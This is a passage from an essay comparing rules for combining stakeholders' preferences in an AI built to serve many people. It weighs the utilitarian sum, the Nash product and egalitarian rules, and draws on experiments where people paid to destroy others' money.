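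Critics of adding utilities often bring up the utility monster, someone who gets so much more utility from resources than other people that maximizing the sum means giving them everything. A commenter on the essay about Yudkowsky's proposal answers that we can multiply the monster's utilities by a small number. That works, but the designer then has to decide who counts as a monster.

A designer can avoid case-by-case decisions by adopting a general rule for rescaling utilities (normalisation), but even technical details of the rule affect the result. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes averaging stakeholders' priorities for a transplant policy after scaling each list of priorities so that the squares of its entries add up to 1. It mentions scaling the entries themselves to add up to 1 as an alternative. Suppose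 one stakeholder cares only about urgency, and another cares equally about urgency and expected benefit. In the average, a unit of urgency counts as much as about 2.4 units of benefit with the first method and 3 with the second. A patient who is one unit less urgent than another but would benefit by 2.7 units more therefore gets the heart under the first method but not the second.

Range normalisation sets each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1. An earlier proof in favour of it, by Dhillon and Mertens, did not cover people with opposite preferences. Peitler and Schlag give two versions that do, and they differ in which options define the range. One uses only the options currently available, so everyone's stake in a yes-or-no question is 1 and the sum becomes a majority vote.

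Peitler and Schlag describe a case where adding range-normalised utilities would be terrible. Four children would each get 1,001 toys under one plan and 1,000 under another, and a fifth child would die under the first plan and recover under the second. If these are the only two options, the range-normalised total is 4 for the first plan and 1 for the second. Their other version takes the range from everything that could conceivably happen. Each of the four could also have died, so one extra toy is worth almost nothing on their scales, and the total favours the plan that saves the fifth child.

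Scaling each person's utilities by their range over all conceivable outcomes brings back problems from the worst-case point and from using death as the fallback. Suppose A and B value everyone dying at −99 and −100, and each values their own best outcome at 1. Their ranges are 100 and 101, so the monument counts for slightly more on A's scale than on B's, and A wins outright. This 1% difference had the same effect under the product with death as the fallback.

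Abdullah's choice of a charitable project shows that irrelevant options also cause problems for the sum. The table gives each project's range-normalised total, with equal weights on his two moral views.

| Project | Total without the rat study | Total with the rat study |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| Vegan leaflets | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Disease eradication | 1.40 | 1.83 |
| Rat study | not available | 0 |

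As with the product, adding a project that nobody would choose moves the money from disease eradication to cash transfers. This also happens if we give each view the same variance across the projects instead of the same range. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the remedy is also the same, which is to measure the spread of utilities only on the Pareto frontier.

Normalisation can bring back threats. On a fixed common scale, a hostile group gains nothing from the hell it would like to create, because the sum has no fallback in which that hell might happen. But in Yudkowsky's example, hell is 100 times as bad for the other 99% as heaven is good. If the range used for normalisation includes hell, the difference between heaven and nothing shrinks to 1/101 of each victim's scale. Giving all resources to the hostile 1% then adds 0.01 to the average and subtracts only 0.0098, so the 1% gets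 everything. Normalising over the Pareto frontier solves this if the group would be just as happy with harmless control of the resources, because hell is then off the frontier. It doesn't help against fanatics who care only about punishment. If they value a lesser punishment half as highly as the maximum, the normalised sum selects the lesser one with certainty once the maximum is about 200 times as bad for the victims as the lesser one.

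Variance normalisation has a better justification than most methods. According to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord showed that equalising variances gives everyone the same chance of changing the outcome if we know very little about what people want. But variance depends on the number of options or how likely they are, so listing an option twice can change the answer.

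Treutlein objects to normalisation more generally because it chooses a compromise implicitly. The designer picks a scaling method that sounds fair and only afterwards finds out who gains and who loses. Some stakeholders may end up worse off than with no deal, as in the earlier example with gains of −1 and 3, and would then refuse to take part. Treutlein would first use a bargaining rule to choose a point on the Pareto frontier, then derive weights that lead to it. Everyone who cooperates still needs to use the same weights, because people who trade off the same interests at different rates miss out on mutual gains.

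This objection is strong where people are free to walk away and weaker where they aren't. Deriving weights afterwards doesn't work for A and B because their frontier is a straight line, so weights that make one intermediate chance of a monument optimal make all the others optimal too. Garrabrant's scaling, under which the sum and the minimum agree on the Nash solution, has the same limitation.

### Preferring a coin toss

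Supporters of the sum can accept that units are a problem and still argue that the product is irrational, because it can rank tossing a coin for a prize above giving the prize to either person. A single agent with that preference would contradict itself. Compared with a certain win for Ann, the coin toss replaces half of her chance with a win for Bob, so it is an improvement only if a win for Bob is better than a win for Ann. Compared with a certain win for Bob, it is an improvement only if a win for Ann is better.

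Peitler and Schlag's proof against the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions rests on this contradiction. The proof covers any Pareto optimal rule that requires equal expected utility for people in symmetric positions. Such rules violate the second premise of Harsanyi's theorem. Peitler and Schlag describe the result as well known and include it for completeness.

One reply is that a fair group need not behave like one person. If six people want an indivisible slice of pie, rolling a die seems fairer than handing the slice to one of them, even though only one will eat it either way. Peter Diamond made a similar objection to Harsanyi in 1967.

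*Rational Bargaining* (Peitler 2023) offers three explanations of why the coin toss looks attractive. First, people may care about how a decision is made, so that losing a public coin toss is better for them than having someone pass them over. Their utilities should then include the procedure, and the sum can favour a public toss. To test whether randomness has any value of its own, Peitler suggests imagining that the arbitrator tosses the coin in secret. Second, a toss is a natural way to break a tie, and adding utilities allows ties to be broken this way. Third, a toss protects people from a biased arbitrator, but a theory of what an unbiased arbitrator should do can ignore this. Peitler also cites the American Arbitration Association, which reports deciding clearly for one party in over 94.5% of its cases.

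The secret coin is a good test, and it would probably make many people less keen on randomising. But the tie-breaking explanation applies only when the sums are tied. With sixty people against forty, maximising the sum rules out a lottery, so tie-breaking can't explain why someone would think the forty deserve a chance. Peitler recommends a sum of range-normalised gains. He concedes that this rule may give a whole dollar to one of two people, but considers it fair because the rule would equally allow giving the dollar to the other. His rule also measures gains from a disagreement point and leaves nobody below it, so B could still veto the donor's clinic.

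Inconsistency can leave everyone worse off when an AI makes a series of decisions. A commenter on the essay about Yudkowsky's proposal gives an example with three options, worth 0, 1 and 4 to one person and 4, 1 and 0 to another. The AI is equally likely to face a choice between the first two options or between the last two. The sum picks the first option in one case and the last in the other, so each person expects 2. The commenter used the example against maximin, which picks the middle option both times and gives each person 1. The example also counts against the product. If both people get nothing without an agreement, the Nash solution randomizes between the two options in each case, and each person expects 1⅓.

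The Nash solution for each choice is Pareto optimal, so the essay's warning about choices that are bad for everyone doesn't apply to any single choice here. The loss arises only when the AI bargains over each choice separately. If the two people bargained once over a policy for both cases, maximizing the product would also give them 2 each. The example is another reason to bargain over large bundles of decisions, rather than a reason to abandon the product.

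Another participant in that discussion showed why a voluntary agreement may need a lottery. One agent wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another wants to fill it with staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. Both would do better with a 50:50 lottery than with a fight, but an AI that was certain to make paperclips, or certain to make staples, would leave one of them worse off than fighting.

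A proposed solution is to toss the coin before building the AI, then build it to consistently maximise whichever sum the coin selects. Such an AI would not toss again after seeing the result, whereas one that valued the lottery itself might. The critic objected that the AI would no longer embody what the two agents jointly want. This seems a minor drawback for a designer, since both agents get the chances they agreed to and the AI's later choices are consistent. The method is harder to use when the AI also makes other decisions. For the forty to prevail over the sixty, each of the forty would need more than 1.5 times the weight of each of the sixty, and that advantage would carry over to every other decision.

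### The comparison with moral uncertainty

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare the two rules as ways to handle one person's moral doubts. The alternative to bargaining is maximising expected choiceworthiness, which multiplies the value each moral theory gives an option by the person's confidence in that theory and adds up the results. This is the utilitarian sum with theories in place of people.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt credit bargaining with avoiding comparisons of units between theories, and call the two approaches about equally good at ignoring irrelevant options. They favour the sum on two other points, the first of which is risk. Suppose one act has values of 2 and 1 on two theories if a coin lands heads, and 1 and 2 if it lands tails. Another has values of 2 and 1 either way. Both acts have the same expected total, but the product of expected values is higher for the first, at 1.5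 × 1.5 = 2.25 against 2 × 1 = 2. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that this looks like sensible caution, but argue that it is the wrong kind, because the product depends only on expected utilities. It can rank an act that will end in either triumph or disaster on every theory as highly as an act that is safe on every theory.

Second, the product gave Jenny different answers when she took her two decisions separately and together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds and say that the sum doesn't have it. On their numbers, killing one person scores 1 higher than letting two die under the first theory and 19 lower under the second, so letting two die has the higher sum, whether or not Jenny decides about the million dollars at the same time.

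That holds only if Jenny fixes the units once for all her decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's main standard of comparison is a version of the sum that takes its units from the spread of the available options. If Jenny applies this version to the first question alone, each theory has a stake of 1, and the two tie. With 51% confidence in the first theory, she would kill one person if she took the questions separately and let two die if she took them together. The sum avoids this problem of small worlds only if its units come from either a common scale of value or a range that covers every possible option. The argument therefore supports the sum most strongly for people who believe that a common scale exists.

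Avoiding fanaticism may be a reason to favour bargaining. In one of the paper's cases, Heiyau is almost sure that insects can't suffer, but knows that about 10 quintillion of them are alive at any time. The expected suffering is so large that she devotes nearly all her time and money to insects. Maximising expected choiceworthiness can require this. The Nash solution is somewhat more resistant to fanaticism, though not immune, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are not sure that fanaticism is always a mistake.

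They tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of adding utilities, and they consider fanaticism the most plausible ground for disagreeing. There are other grounds when the parties are people, because forty people who lose every decision to sixty others have a complaint that a moral theory in the same position would not. Their complaint doesn't show that multiplying gains is the right rule, since a designer could also respond by giving priority to whoever is worst off.

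## Raising the worst-off stakeholder first

An egalitarian would answer the forty by choosing the option whose worst-off person does best. This is maximin, and its refinement, leximin, breaks ties by comparing the next worst off. Saglam, an economist, credits the equal-gains rule to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society gives priority to its least advantaged members. The rule is appealing because tiny benefits for many others can't outweigh a large benefit to one badly placed person.

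### One man against a million

Vanessa Kosoy hoped that an AI with many users could give each of them at least a private utopia, as isolated from the others as that user wished. Nash bargaining might not achieve this for notorious people whom millions want to punish. Kosoy thought the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution looked better here because it more or less maximises a minimum over all users.

The Nash product and Kalai-Smorodinsky can give very different results. Suppose the fallback is everyone dying, which all users value at 0. One man values being left alone at 1 and being punished at barely more than 0. A million others value their lives at 1 if he is punished and 0.99 if he isn't, so they care far more about living than about punishing him. If q is the chance that he is left alone, the Nash product is q × (1 − 0.01q)^1,000,000, which is largest when q is about one in ten thousand. Kalai-Smorodinsky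 sets q equal to 1 − 0.01q, which gives him a 99% chance of being left alone. Adding another million people who want him punished would halve his chance under the Nash product but leave it unchanged under Kalai-Smorodinsky.

Kalai-Smorodinsky also copes better with a terrible fallback. When A valued everyone dying at −99 and B at −100, this small difference gave A the monument for certain under the product. Maximin does the same, because A has less to gain from survival and so counts as worse off. Kalai-Smorodinsky instead makes both fall short of their best by the same fraction of their possible gain. If A prefers a bare square to the fallback by α, and B prefers a monument to it by β, the chance of a monument is

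(1 + β)/(2 + α + β).

With α = 99 and β = 100, A's chance is 50.2%. A large difference in fear of death still matters, since α = 0 and β = 100 would give A a 99% chance.

*Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) studies groups whose members simply like or dislike each option and want the highest chance of one they like. If each of n people names an option they like and one of these is drawn with equal probability, everyone has at least a 1/n chance of a liked outcome. Leximin maximises the smallest chance first, so it must guarantee at least 1/n. Maximising the product of the chances also guarantees 1/n, but leximin often gives an isolated person much more. If a million people want one man punished, he wants to be left alone, and gains are measured from the worst-case point, he escapes with probability one half under leximin.

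Kosoy warned that huge differences between people's best possible outcomes might undermine the guarantee of a private utopia. Suppose ten people share a fund and get nothing if they fail to agree. For nine of them, utility equals their share of the fund. The tenth wants only 1% of it, and his utility rises linearly from 0 to 1 as his share grows to that amount. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives everyone 11.1% of their maximum utility, so the tenth person gets about a ninth of what he wants. Maximizing the product of utilities gives him the full 1% and lowers the others' shares only from 11.1% to 11.0%. Giving everyone an equal fraction of their maximum can therefore be a poor guarantee for someone with modest wants.

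### Gains in fixed proportions

A simpler egalitarian rule comes from Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*. The designer chooses a positive number pᵢ for each stakeholder, then moves from the disagreement point d to

d + t × (p₁, p₂, …, pₙ),

with t as large as the feasible set allows. Everyone's gains therefore stay in fixed proportions. If all the numbers are equal, so are the gains.

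The main argument for these rules is that nobody loses when new options appear. Suppose an AI can give A and B a utility of 1 each, then discovers an option that gives A 2 and B nothing. If lotteries are allowed, Kalai-Smorodinsky now gives A about 1.33 and B about 0.67, because A's best possible outcome has improved. The equal-gains rule leaves both at 1. Kıbrıs shows that it is the only rule that has this protection, treats the parties symmetrically, does not depend on where each utility scale has its zero, and never chooses an outcome that everyone could improve on. The protection is attractive for an AI whose abilities will keep growing, since people would have no reason to fear its improvements.

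The price, as with Ann and Ben's pie, is that changing the units of one person's utility changes the result.

### When the fallback is feasible

Direct opposition is as much of a problem for these rules as for the product. If the fallback is a bare square and no clinic, A gains m, B gains −m and C gains h. The smallest gain is zero if the square stays bare and negative otherwise. Maximin therefore leaves the square bare and ranks a full clinic and no clinic equally.

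Kalai's rules break the tie in favor of the worst option, the fallback. They have to raise A, B and C together, which is impossible, so C gets nothing even if the clinic has its own budget.

Kalai-Smorodinsky divides each person's gain by the largest gain that person could have at a permitted outcome. For A and B this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Roth (1979), in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*, describes the rule in a way that avoids the division. The ideal point lists the most that each person could get at any permitted outcome, and the rule picks the farthest possible point along the line from the disagreement point to the ideal point. In the monument example, only C's utility changes along this line, so C gets the full clinic. A designer has to define the ideal point carefully, because Kıbrıs mentions a variant that uses each person's best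 feasible outcome, whether or not the others would permit it. If the fallback is a coin toss, moving along that variant's line would require both A and B to gain, which is impossible because they are directly opposed, so the rule stays at the fallback and C gets nothing.

Leximin gives C the full clinic without any such care. A and B gain zero whatever happens to the clinic, so leximin moves on to C. If C and D want clinics in different districts and share one budget, leximin divides the money equally, provided their utilities are on the same scale. But it leaves the monument question at the fallback outcome, so the donor's clinic still doesn't open when the square is bare.

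### Everyone at zero

With three or more people, Kalai-Smorodinsky can fail even when everyone could gain. Roth's counterexample, adapted here to the town, includes two people whose interests conflict. Suppose the clinic will open only once the town settles the monument question, and leaving it unsettled is worth 0 to everyone. Building the monument gives A, B and C utilities of 1, 0 and 1, and deciding against it gives them 0, 1 and 1. A coin toss between the two would give them expected utilities of ½, ½ and 1.

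Each person's best possible utility is 1, so Kalai-Smorodinsky requires equal gains for all three. But C benefits from either decision, and C's gain is always the sum of A's and B's. The three gains can be equal only if they are all zero, so the rule leaves the whole town at the fallback. If the town could throw benefits away, then under this rule it would toss the coin and close half the clinic, so that C also got ½. The Nash solution is the coin toss with the full clinic.

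Roth proved that no rule for three or more people can keep everything that made Kalai-Smorodinsky attractive for two, namely Pareto optimality, symmetry and a guarantee that nobody loses when the options expand without changing anyone's best possible outcome. In the example, any Pareto optimal rule must give C a utility of 1. If the options expand to every combination of utilities between 0 and 1 that adds up to at most 2, the new problem is symmetric, so a symmetric and Pareto optimal rule gives everyone ⅔. C then drops from 1 to ⅔, even though all the old options remain and nobody's best possible outcome has changed.

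*Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) gives up part of that promise. Its rule rescales each person's utility so that the fallback is 0 and the ideal is 1, then applies leximin. In Roth's example, it raises A and B to ½ and C to 1, which matches the Nash solution. *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions* (Driesen, 2016) confirms that this rule is always efficient and restates the weaker promise that a person must not lose from an expansion that leaves the combinations available to everyone else unchanged. This doesn't protect C in Roth's larger problem, because the expansion lets A and B both have 1 for the first time.

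This fix works well for ordinary groups, and its drawback is small, since only some expansions of the feasible set can now hurt anyone. It doesn't help if A and B are directly opposed from a feasible fallback, because each one's ideal payoff is then their fallback payoff, and the same payoff can't be rescaled to both 0 and 1.

### Sixty against forty

The worst-case point avoids these breakdowns because everyone can gain relative to it. The egalitarian rules then give a definite answer to the dispute between sixty supporters of the monument and forty opponents. If everyone has the same stake, a supporter gains m and an opponent gains 1 − m, so the smallest gain is largest at m = ½. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the same result. The table compares this result with those of the sum and the product. Its last column shows that adding C and the donor's clinic barely changes the monument's chances.

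| Rule | Monument : bare square | Average number out of 100 who get their way | C's share of the donor's clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100 : 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Product | 60 : 40 | 52 | 81% |
| Leximin | 50 : 50 | 50 | 100% |

Moral philosophers have long debated the same three answers. In *The Aid That Leaves Something to Chance*, Walden (2014) imagines three castaways on one island and two on another, with a rescuer who can reach only one island before a monster kills whoever is left behind. Consequentialists would save the three, which matches maximizing the sum. John Taurek would toss a coin, which matches leximin, because a rescuer owes something to each castaway and people can't be added up like commodities. Only a coin toss gives all five the highest equal chance of rescue.

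Frances Kamm objects that we would also toss a coin to choose between saving one person and saving one other. If adding people to an island makes no difference, the rescuer seems to deny that each of them matters equally. Jens Timmermann therefore favours drawing one castaway's name and going to that person's island, which gives the larger group a 3/5 chance and the smaller 2/5, the same chances as the Nash product gives. John Broome accepts that Taurek is right about fairness, but thinks the good of saving more people often outweighs fairness.

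Walden adds that a kind of lottery has already taken place. If the rescuer knows nothing about the castaways, each had a 3/5 chance of ending up on the larger island, so saving the larger group is as fair as drawing lots. This argument works less well for the monument, because people hold their views for reasons, and a minority that keeps losing gets little comfort from being told that its members might have been born into the majority.

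Aziz and colleagues make Kamm's objection more concrete. Leximin treats people with identical preferences as a single person, so 59 of the 60 supporters could stay home without changing the result. They think this is reasonable for a club that must offer every member some important training, but not for a city budget or a broadcaster's schedule, where numbers should matter. Under the Nash product, a group with 10% of the members and identical preferences gets what it likes at least 10% of the time.

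Ignoring the size of each camp also rewards disagreement. If the sixty split into three groups of twenty, each wanting a different monument and disliking everything else, leximin gives each of the four camps a 25% chance. The chance of some monument rises from 50% to 75%, even though no more people want one. Under the Nash product, it stays at 60%. This makes the product more convincing than leximin for a dispute about a square. The case for ignoring numbers is much stronger when the question is whether a million people may torment one man.

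### Whether the product is always in the middle

The Nash product's 60% lies between the other rules' 50% and 100%. Rachmilevitch proves that the product also falls between the other two rules when two people divide a pie, provided each person's utility rises ever more slowly with their share and is 0 when they get none. Maximising the sum equalises marginal utility, which is how much a little more pie would add to each person's utility. The egalitarian rule equalises utility itself, and maximising the product equalises the ratio of marginal utility to utility. If the product gave Ann more pie than both other rules do, her marginal utility would be lower than Ben's and her utility higher, so their ratios could not be equal. If it gave her less than both, her marginal utility would be higher than Ben's and her utility lower, so the ratios would again differ.

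Rachmilevitch also asks whether the Nash solution is closer to equal gains or to the split that maximizes the sum of utilities. Ann and Ben divide a pie, and Ann's utility is her share raised to the power a, while Ben's is his share raised to the power b. If the powers are different and both between 0 and 1, the Nash solution is closer to the maximum sum when a + b is below 1 and closer to equal gains when it is above 1. Two people become almost directly opposed as both powers approach 1, so the Nash solution for them is closer to equal gains. With powers of 0.9 and 0.8, Ann gets 52.0% under equal gains, 52.9% under Nash and 57.8% under the maximum sum. This measure of closeness is partly a convention, though, because it compares utility with marginal utility and so depends on treating the whole pie as one unit.

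The proof doesn't cover direct opposition, where each person's marginal utility is constant, but the result still holds for two opposed camps of any size if gains are measured from the worst-case point. Let m be the chance of building the monument, s each supporter's stake and r each opponent's. Equalizing gains requires ms = (1 − m)r, so m = r/(s + r). Maximizing the product of gains sets m to the supporters' share of the population. Maximizing the sum sets m to 1 when that share is above r/(s + r) and to 0 when it is below. The product's choice of m is therefore always between those of equal gains and the sum, whatever units the designer chooses.

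If the fallback is feasible and A and B are the only stakeholders, the result holds trivially, because the product and the egalitarian rule both have to stay at the fallback. With other stakeholders involved, the product is not guaranteed to lie in the middle, since Rachmilevitch's counterexample has only three stakeholders.

### Oscar the Grouch

The classic objection to maximin is that one person who is hard to please can hold everyone else down. Garrabrant illustrates it with Oscar the Grouch, a television puppet who hates everything. Oscar gets a tiny fraction of a unit of utility in the best possible world and zero in the worst. If everyone else could easily have more than that, maximin requires devoting almost everything to Oscar. He is the egalitarian counterpart of the Cookie Monster, who gets everything when the sum of utilities is maximized.

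Direct opposition can put ordinary people in Oscar's position. A and B care a great deal about the monument, but if the fallback is a coin toss, neither can gain on that issue without hurting the other. They can both gain only from some trivial interest they share, such as a clean square, which is worth e to each of them and paid for from the clinic's budget. Maximin makes their gains equal to C's, which means spending a share 1/(1 + e) of the budget on cleaning. With e = 0.01, that is 99%. Kalai-Smorodinsky spends two thirds, as the Nash product did.

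As e shrinks, C's share under maximin falls towards zero, but when e is exactly zero, leximin gives C the whole clinic. This jump is even larger than the one under the Nash product.

Measuring gains from the worst-case point solves this problem for the Nash product, but not for maximin. A and B each gain 0.5 from the coin toss, while C gains 1 from a full clinic. Maximin cuts the clinic by almost half to raise A and B to about 0.505. Kalai-Smorodinsky cuts it by exactly half for any positive e. An egalitarian might accept such a cut to help people in real need, but A and B count as badly off here only because they disagree about a monument.

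One reply is that Oscar is an artefact of units. Garrabrant points out that rescaling utilities, or moving their zero points, can create an arbitrarily powerful monster. Kalai-Smorodinsky removes the Oscars that result from small units, because it measures each person's gain against the most that person could have. In the clean square case, this reduces the damage from 99% of the budget to two thirds. It doesn't help when someone's wishes really conflict with everyone else's, because it then gives that person as much weight as all the others combined.

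Raising the worst-off stakeholder first is dangerous when that stakeholder is hostile. If bargaining starts from the worst-case point, one fanatic whose only wish is to torment a million people has a 50% chance of doing so under maximin or Kalai-Smorodinsky. Under the Nash product, the chance is about one in a million. Maximin and Kalai-Smorodinsky give the fanatic such a high chance because they ignore how many people are on each side, which is also why they protect a hated man from a crowd.

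Threats also gain the fanatic more under an egalitarian rule. In Yudkowsky's example of a hostile 1%, with a random dictator as the fallback, the Nash product gave the group 2% of all resources. The equal-gains rule splits the surplus over the fallback evenly and gives the group 51%. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives it almost the same share. An egalitarian rule therefore depends even more than the Nash product does on denosing or filtering hostile preferences first.

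## How often people's values are directly opposed

An egalitarian rule that gives one fanatic an even chance of tormenting a million people is tolerable only if no such fanatic exists. The Nash product has a similar weakness, since one directly opposed pair can make it zero. A designer who thinks such pairs are very rare, or only shallowly opposed, may be content to patch the product, but a designer who thinks a few are certain to exist needs a rule that still works when they do.

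### Rivals, enemies and status seekers

People who disagree about one yes-or-no question are seldom opposed over everything, because that would require them to disagree about every other issue too and give the issues the same relative weights. *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, by Tomasik, imagines a conflict between deep ecologists, who want to keep wild nature as it is, and animal welfarists, who would remove most of it to prevent wild animals from suffering. Each side has an even chance of building the first AI that can control the future. If victory is worth 100 and defeat 0, fighting has an expected value of 50 for each side. But the ecologists care most about large animals and the variety of species, so the welfarists could concentrate on removing insects. Tomasik suggests that such a deal might be worth 60 to each side. Each would then gain 10 compared with fighting, and the product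 of their gains would be 10 × 10 = 100.

Hostility also comes in degrees. Let x be Ann's money and y be Ben's, both in pounds. If Ann would give up s pounds to destroy one of Ben's, her utility is x − sy. If Ben would give up r pounds to destroy one of Ann's, his utility is y − rx. Suppose an AI has extra money to hand out. Both gain if Ann's extra money is more than s times Ben's, and Ben's is more than r times Ann's. This is possible whenever s × r is below 1. For example, if s and r are both 0.25, giving each of them an extra pound raises both utilities by 0.75. When s × r equals 1, Ben's utility is −r times Ann's, so they are directly opposed.

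Ordinary rivals have an s and r of zero. They are directly opposed over how to divide a fixed amount of resources, but more resources can benefit both. Two people who each care only about being richer than the other have an s and r of 1, so no amount of extra money can make both better off.

### Why trade might be enough

Vanessa Kosoy thinks most people care little about what happens far away from them, although they may claim to care more. If so, giving each person a private utopia would satisfy nearly everyone, and few of their remaining wishes would conflict.

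Abundance could also make it easier to reach a deal. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how good the long-term future could be, notes that people's wants for themselves tend to level off as they get richer, while their wants for the world level off more slowly. Someone a million times richer could satisfy the first kind and still have plenty left for the second. Groups that want different things could then divide the universe. In one of the essay's examples, people with ordinary ideas of a good life get the Milky Way and total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, get all the other reachable galaxies, which gives both groups nearly everything they want.

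Some values can even be satisfied with the same resources. If one group wants minds to be blissful and another wants them to be wise, the two groups can create minds that are both. A minority that cares about digital minds could also offer an indifferent majority something in return for treating those minds well, and it would not need to offer much if good treatment takes few resources.

People make fewer such deals today than this argument might suggest. The philosopher Toby Ord once proposed that charities for and against gun control agree to cut spending that would cancel out, and give the money to a cause they both support. Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that arranges this. Such deals may be rare because each side overrates its own effectiveness, or because donors give partly to show which side they are on. Forethought expects advanced AI to remove some obstacles to trade by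 enforcing contracts and searching for deals on people's behalf. That would help with mistrust and make negotiating easier, but it would not help where donors want to show which side they are on.

### Where trade runs out

Abundance satisfies wants that need only limited resources, so later disputes will mostly be about wants that have no such limit. Forethought points out that the timing of a Nash bargain therefore matters. Today, a modest share of resources would give many people most of what they want. Once they are very rich, each extra unit of resources may be worth as much to them as the last, which would make them much harder to satisfy.

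The wants that remain don't have to be generous, either. Someone might want to own ever more galaxies, or to have larger works of art than a rival. By the essay's estimate, the world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, only 6% of what their $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return. This is weak evidence about a much wealthier future, but it doesn't suggest that wealth reliably makes people altruistic.

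People with similar values may have less to trade than people with different ones. In another example from the essay, Annie and Bob both value worship but are devoted to different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie can probably make a better deal with Claudia than with Bob, because no act of worship would satisfy both Annie and Bob.

Tomasik describes two other obstacles. First, two agents with incompatible plans would rather gamble than divide all matter between them if each valued a happy mind in proportion to the square of its size. A guaranteed half of the matter would be worth a quarter as much to each agent as all of it, while an even chance of getting everything would be worth half as much. Second, sacred values are hard to trade because offers of money can make people less willing to compromise, though people may still give up one sacred value in exchange for another.

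Status is harder to deal with because one person gains it only when another loses it. A critic of Kosoy's proposal argued that most people's moral views come from competition for standing within and between groups, and doubted that people could compete this way in isolated utopias. Kosoy replied that each utopia could include people created by the AI. This would satisfy someone who wants admirers, but not someone who wants to outrank a particular living rival.

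The world's population is also large enough that rare views matter. If one person in a billion holds a certain view, about eight people alive today hold it. The optimists can be entirely right about what most people want while a few people still refuse every deal.

### Paying to destroy other people's money

Economists have tested for hostility by letting people destroy someone else's money without gaining any themselves. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, put 116 people, mostly students, into groups of four. They all placed bets, but two people in each group received extra money because their surnames came first in the alphabet. Everyone could then anonymously pay 2 to 25 pence for each pound of the others' money they wanted to destroy. Most people did, and the average participant lost almost half of their earnings.

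Much of this looks like envy or a sense of unfairness. People tended to burn the richest participants' money most, and those who missed out on the extra money considered whether others deserved theirs. A fairer division might have satisfied many of them.

*The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2008) reports an experiment that removed most of the reason for envy by giving partners the same expected earnings. Forty students rated magazine advertisements for pay, and after each round they could destroy up to 80 cents of a partner's money. In one version the partner could tell, and in the other, random losses helped hide the destruction. Destroying money cost nothing, so even a faint dislike could have been enough to motivate it. Some students may also have destroyed money because they expected their partner to do the same.

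The table compares these results with later ones.

| Situation | How often people destroyed money |
|---|---|
| Unequal gifts, destruction costs money (Zizzo and Oswald) | 62.5% of people |
| Free, partner can tell (Abbink and Sadrieh) | 8.5% of decisions |
| Free, hidden by random losses (Abbink and Sadrieh) | 39.4% of decisions |
| Costs money, deciding alone (Slovak students) | 4% |
| Costs money, hidden within a group of three (Slovak students) | 13% |
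| Costs money, three people discuss and decide together (Slovak students) | 2% |

The last three rows come from *Nastiness in Groups* (Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with 795 students. In the hidden version, three anonymous people each made a choice, and one choice was drawn at random to count for the whole group, without anyone learning whose it was. An AI that combines billions of anonymous preferences would make individual preferences even harder to trace, so it might pick up hostility that people wouldn't act on alone. Asking people to discuss their preferences first might reduce this.

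Fear explains much of the destruction in other experiments. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews a game in which a player could wipe out a partner's earnings and leave the partner unable to strike back. The destruction rate was 77.8% when both players had this power and zero when only one did. In a similar game, about half of the players struck first, but most of them chose a shield instead when one was available. Across four studies where the victim couldn't retaliate, destruction rates ranged from zero to 15.5%. This range is a better guide to hostile preferences than the higher figures, but it may still be too high, because Bauer and colleagues found less destruction among people who could also help than in a comparable sample of adults who could only do harm.

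*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025), the largest survey of this research, combines data from 24,086 participants in 95 studies. On average, people destroyed money in 29% of the cases where they could. The rate was 14% in games that began with a chance to cooperate and 60% in games where players took turns stealing from each other at a loss. This range suggests that much of the hostility depends on the situation, which a designer can partly control.

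Most of these experiments also show too little hostility to count as direct opposition. Someone who pays 25 pence to destroy a pound has an s of at least 0.25, and two people at that level can still both gain from extra money. Their s could be higher, but experiments rarely test this because they almost always make destruction cost much less than the damage it does. Jeon and Mago found one exception, where destroying money cost the destroyer as much as it cost each other member of the group. Almost nobody destroyed any, but the experimenters had also described the money as common property, which may have discouraged people.

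Some evidence suggests that abundance reduces hostility. In a study of herders in southern Namibia, 40% of those from areas with poor grazing destroyed another person's money, compared with 23% from better areas. Among people who didn't expect to be attacked themselves, the figures were 22% and 7%. The areas were politically and culturally similar, but the comparison can't prove that scarcity caused the difference.

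More wealth may do less to reduce political and moral hostility. In an online experiment with over 400 Americans, also covered by Jeon and Mago, participants destroyed more money when they knew the other person's party. Another American study linked such destruction to relative status and a desire to punish. But better information can sometimes weaken that desire. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people in Japan paid to reduce donations to businesses that had stayed open against the government's request. They destroyed no more than usual when they learned that a business was following safety rules or was at risk of bankruptcy.

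### What people would want on reflection

AI developers also collect datasets, such as PRISM and Community Alignment, that record which chatbot replies people from different countries prefer. These can reveal disagreement, but a choice between two replies doesn't show whether both sides would have been happy with a third, or what they would give up on other issues to get their way. Preferring a blunt reply to a polite one is also weak evidence of how someone wants strangers to fare.

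People's choices today may be a poor guide to what they would want after much more thought. Forethought notes that almost everyone values health and wealth partly because they are useful for many other goals. As technology lets people pursue those other goals directly, that agreement could break down. The essay compares reflection to two people walking from the same starting point, who will still be close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

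Kosoy doubts that reflection changes people this much and thinks their values are largely innate. The critic worried that many people would ask an AI to strengthen their moral convictions instead of testing them. Experiments with small sums of money can't settle this dispute.

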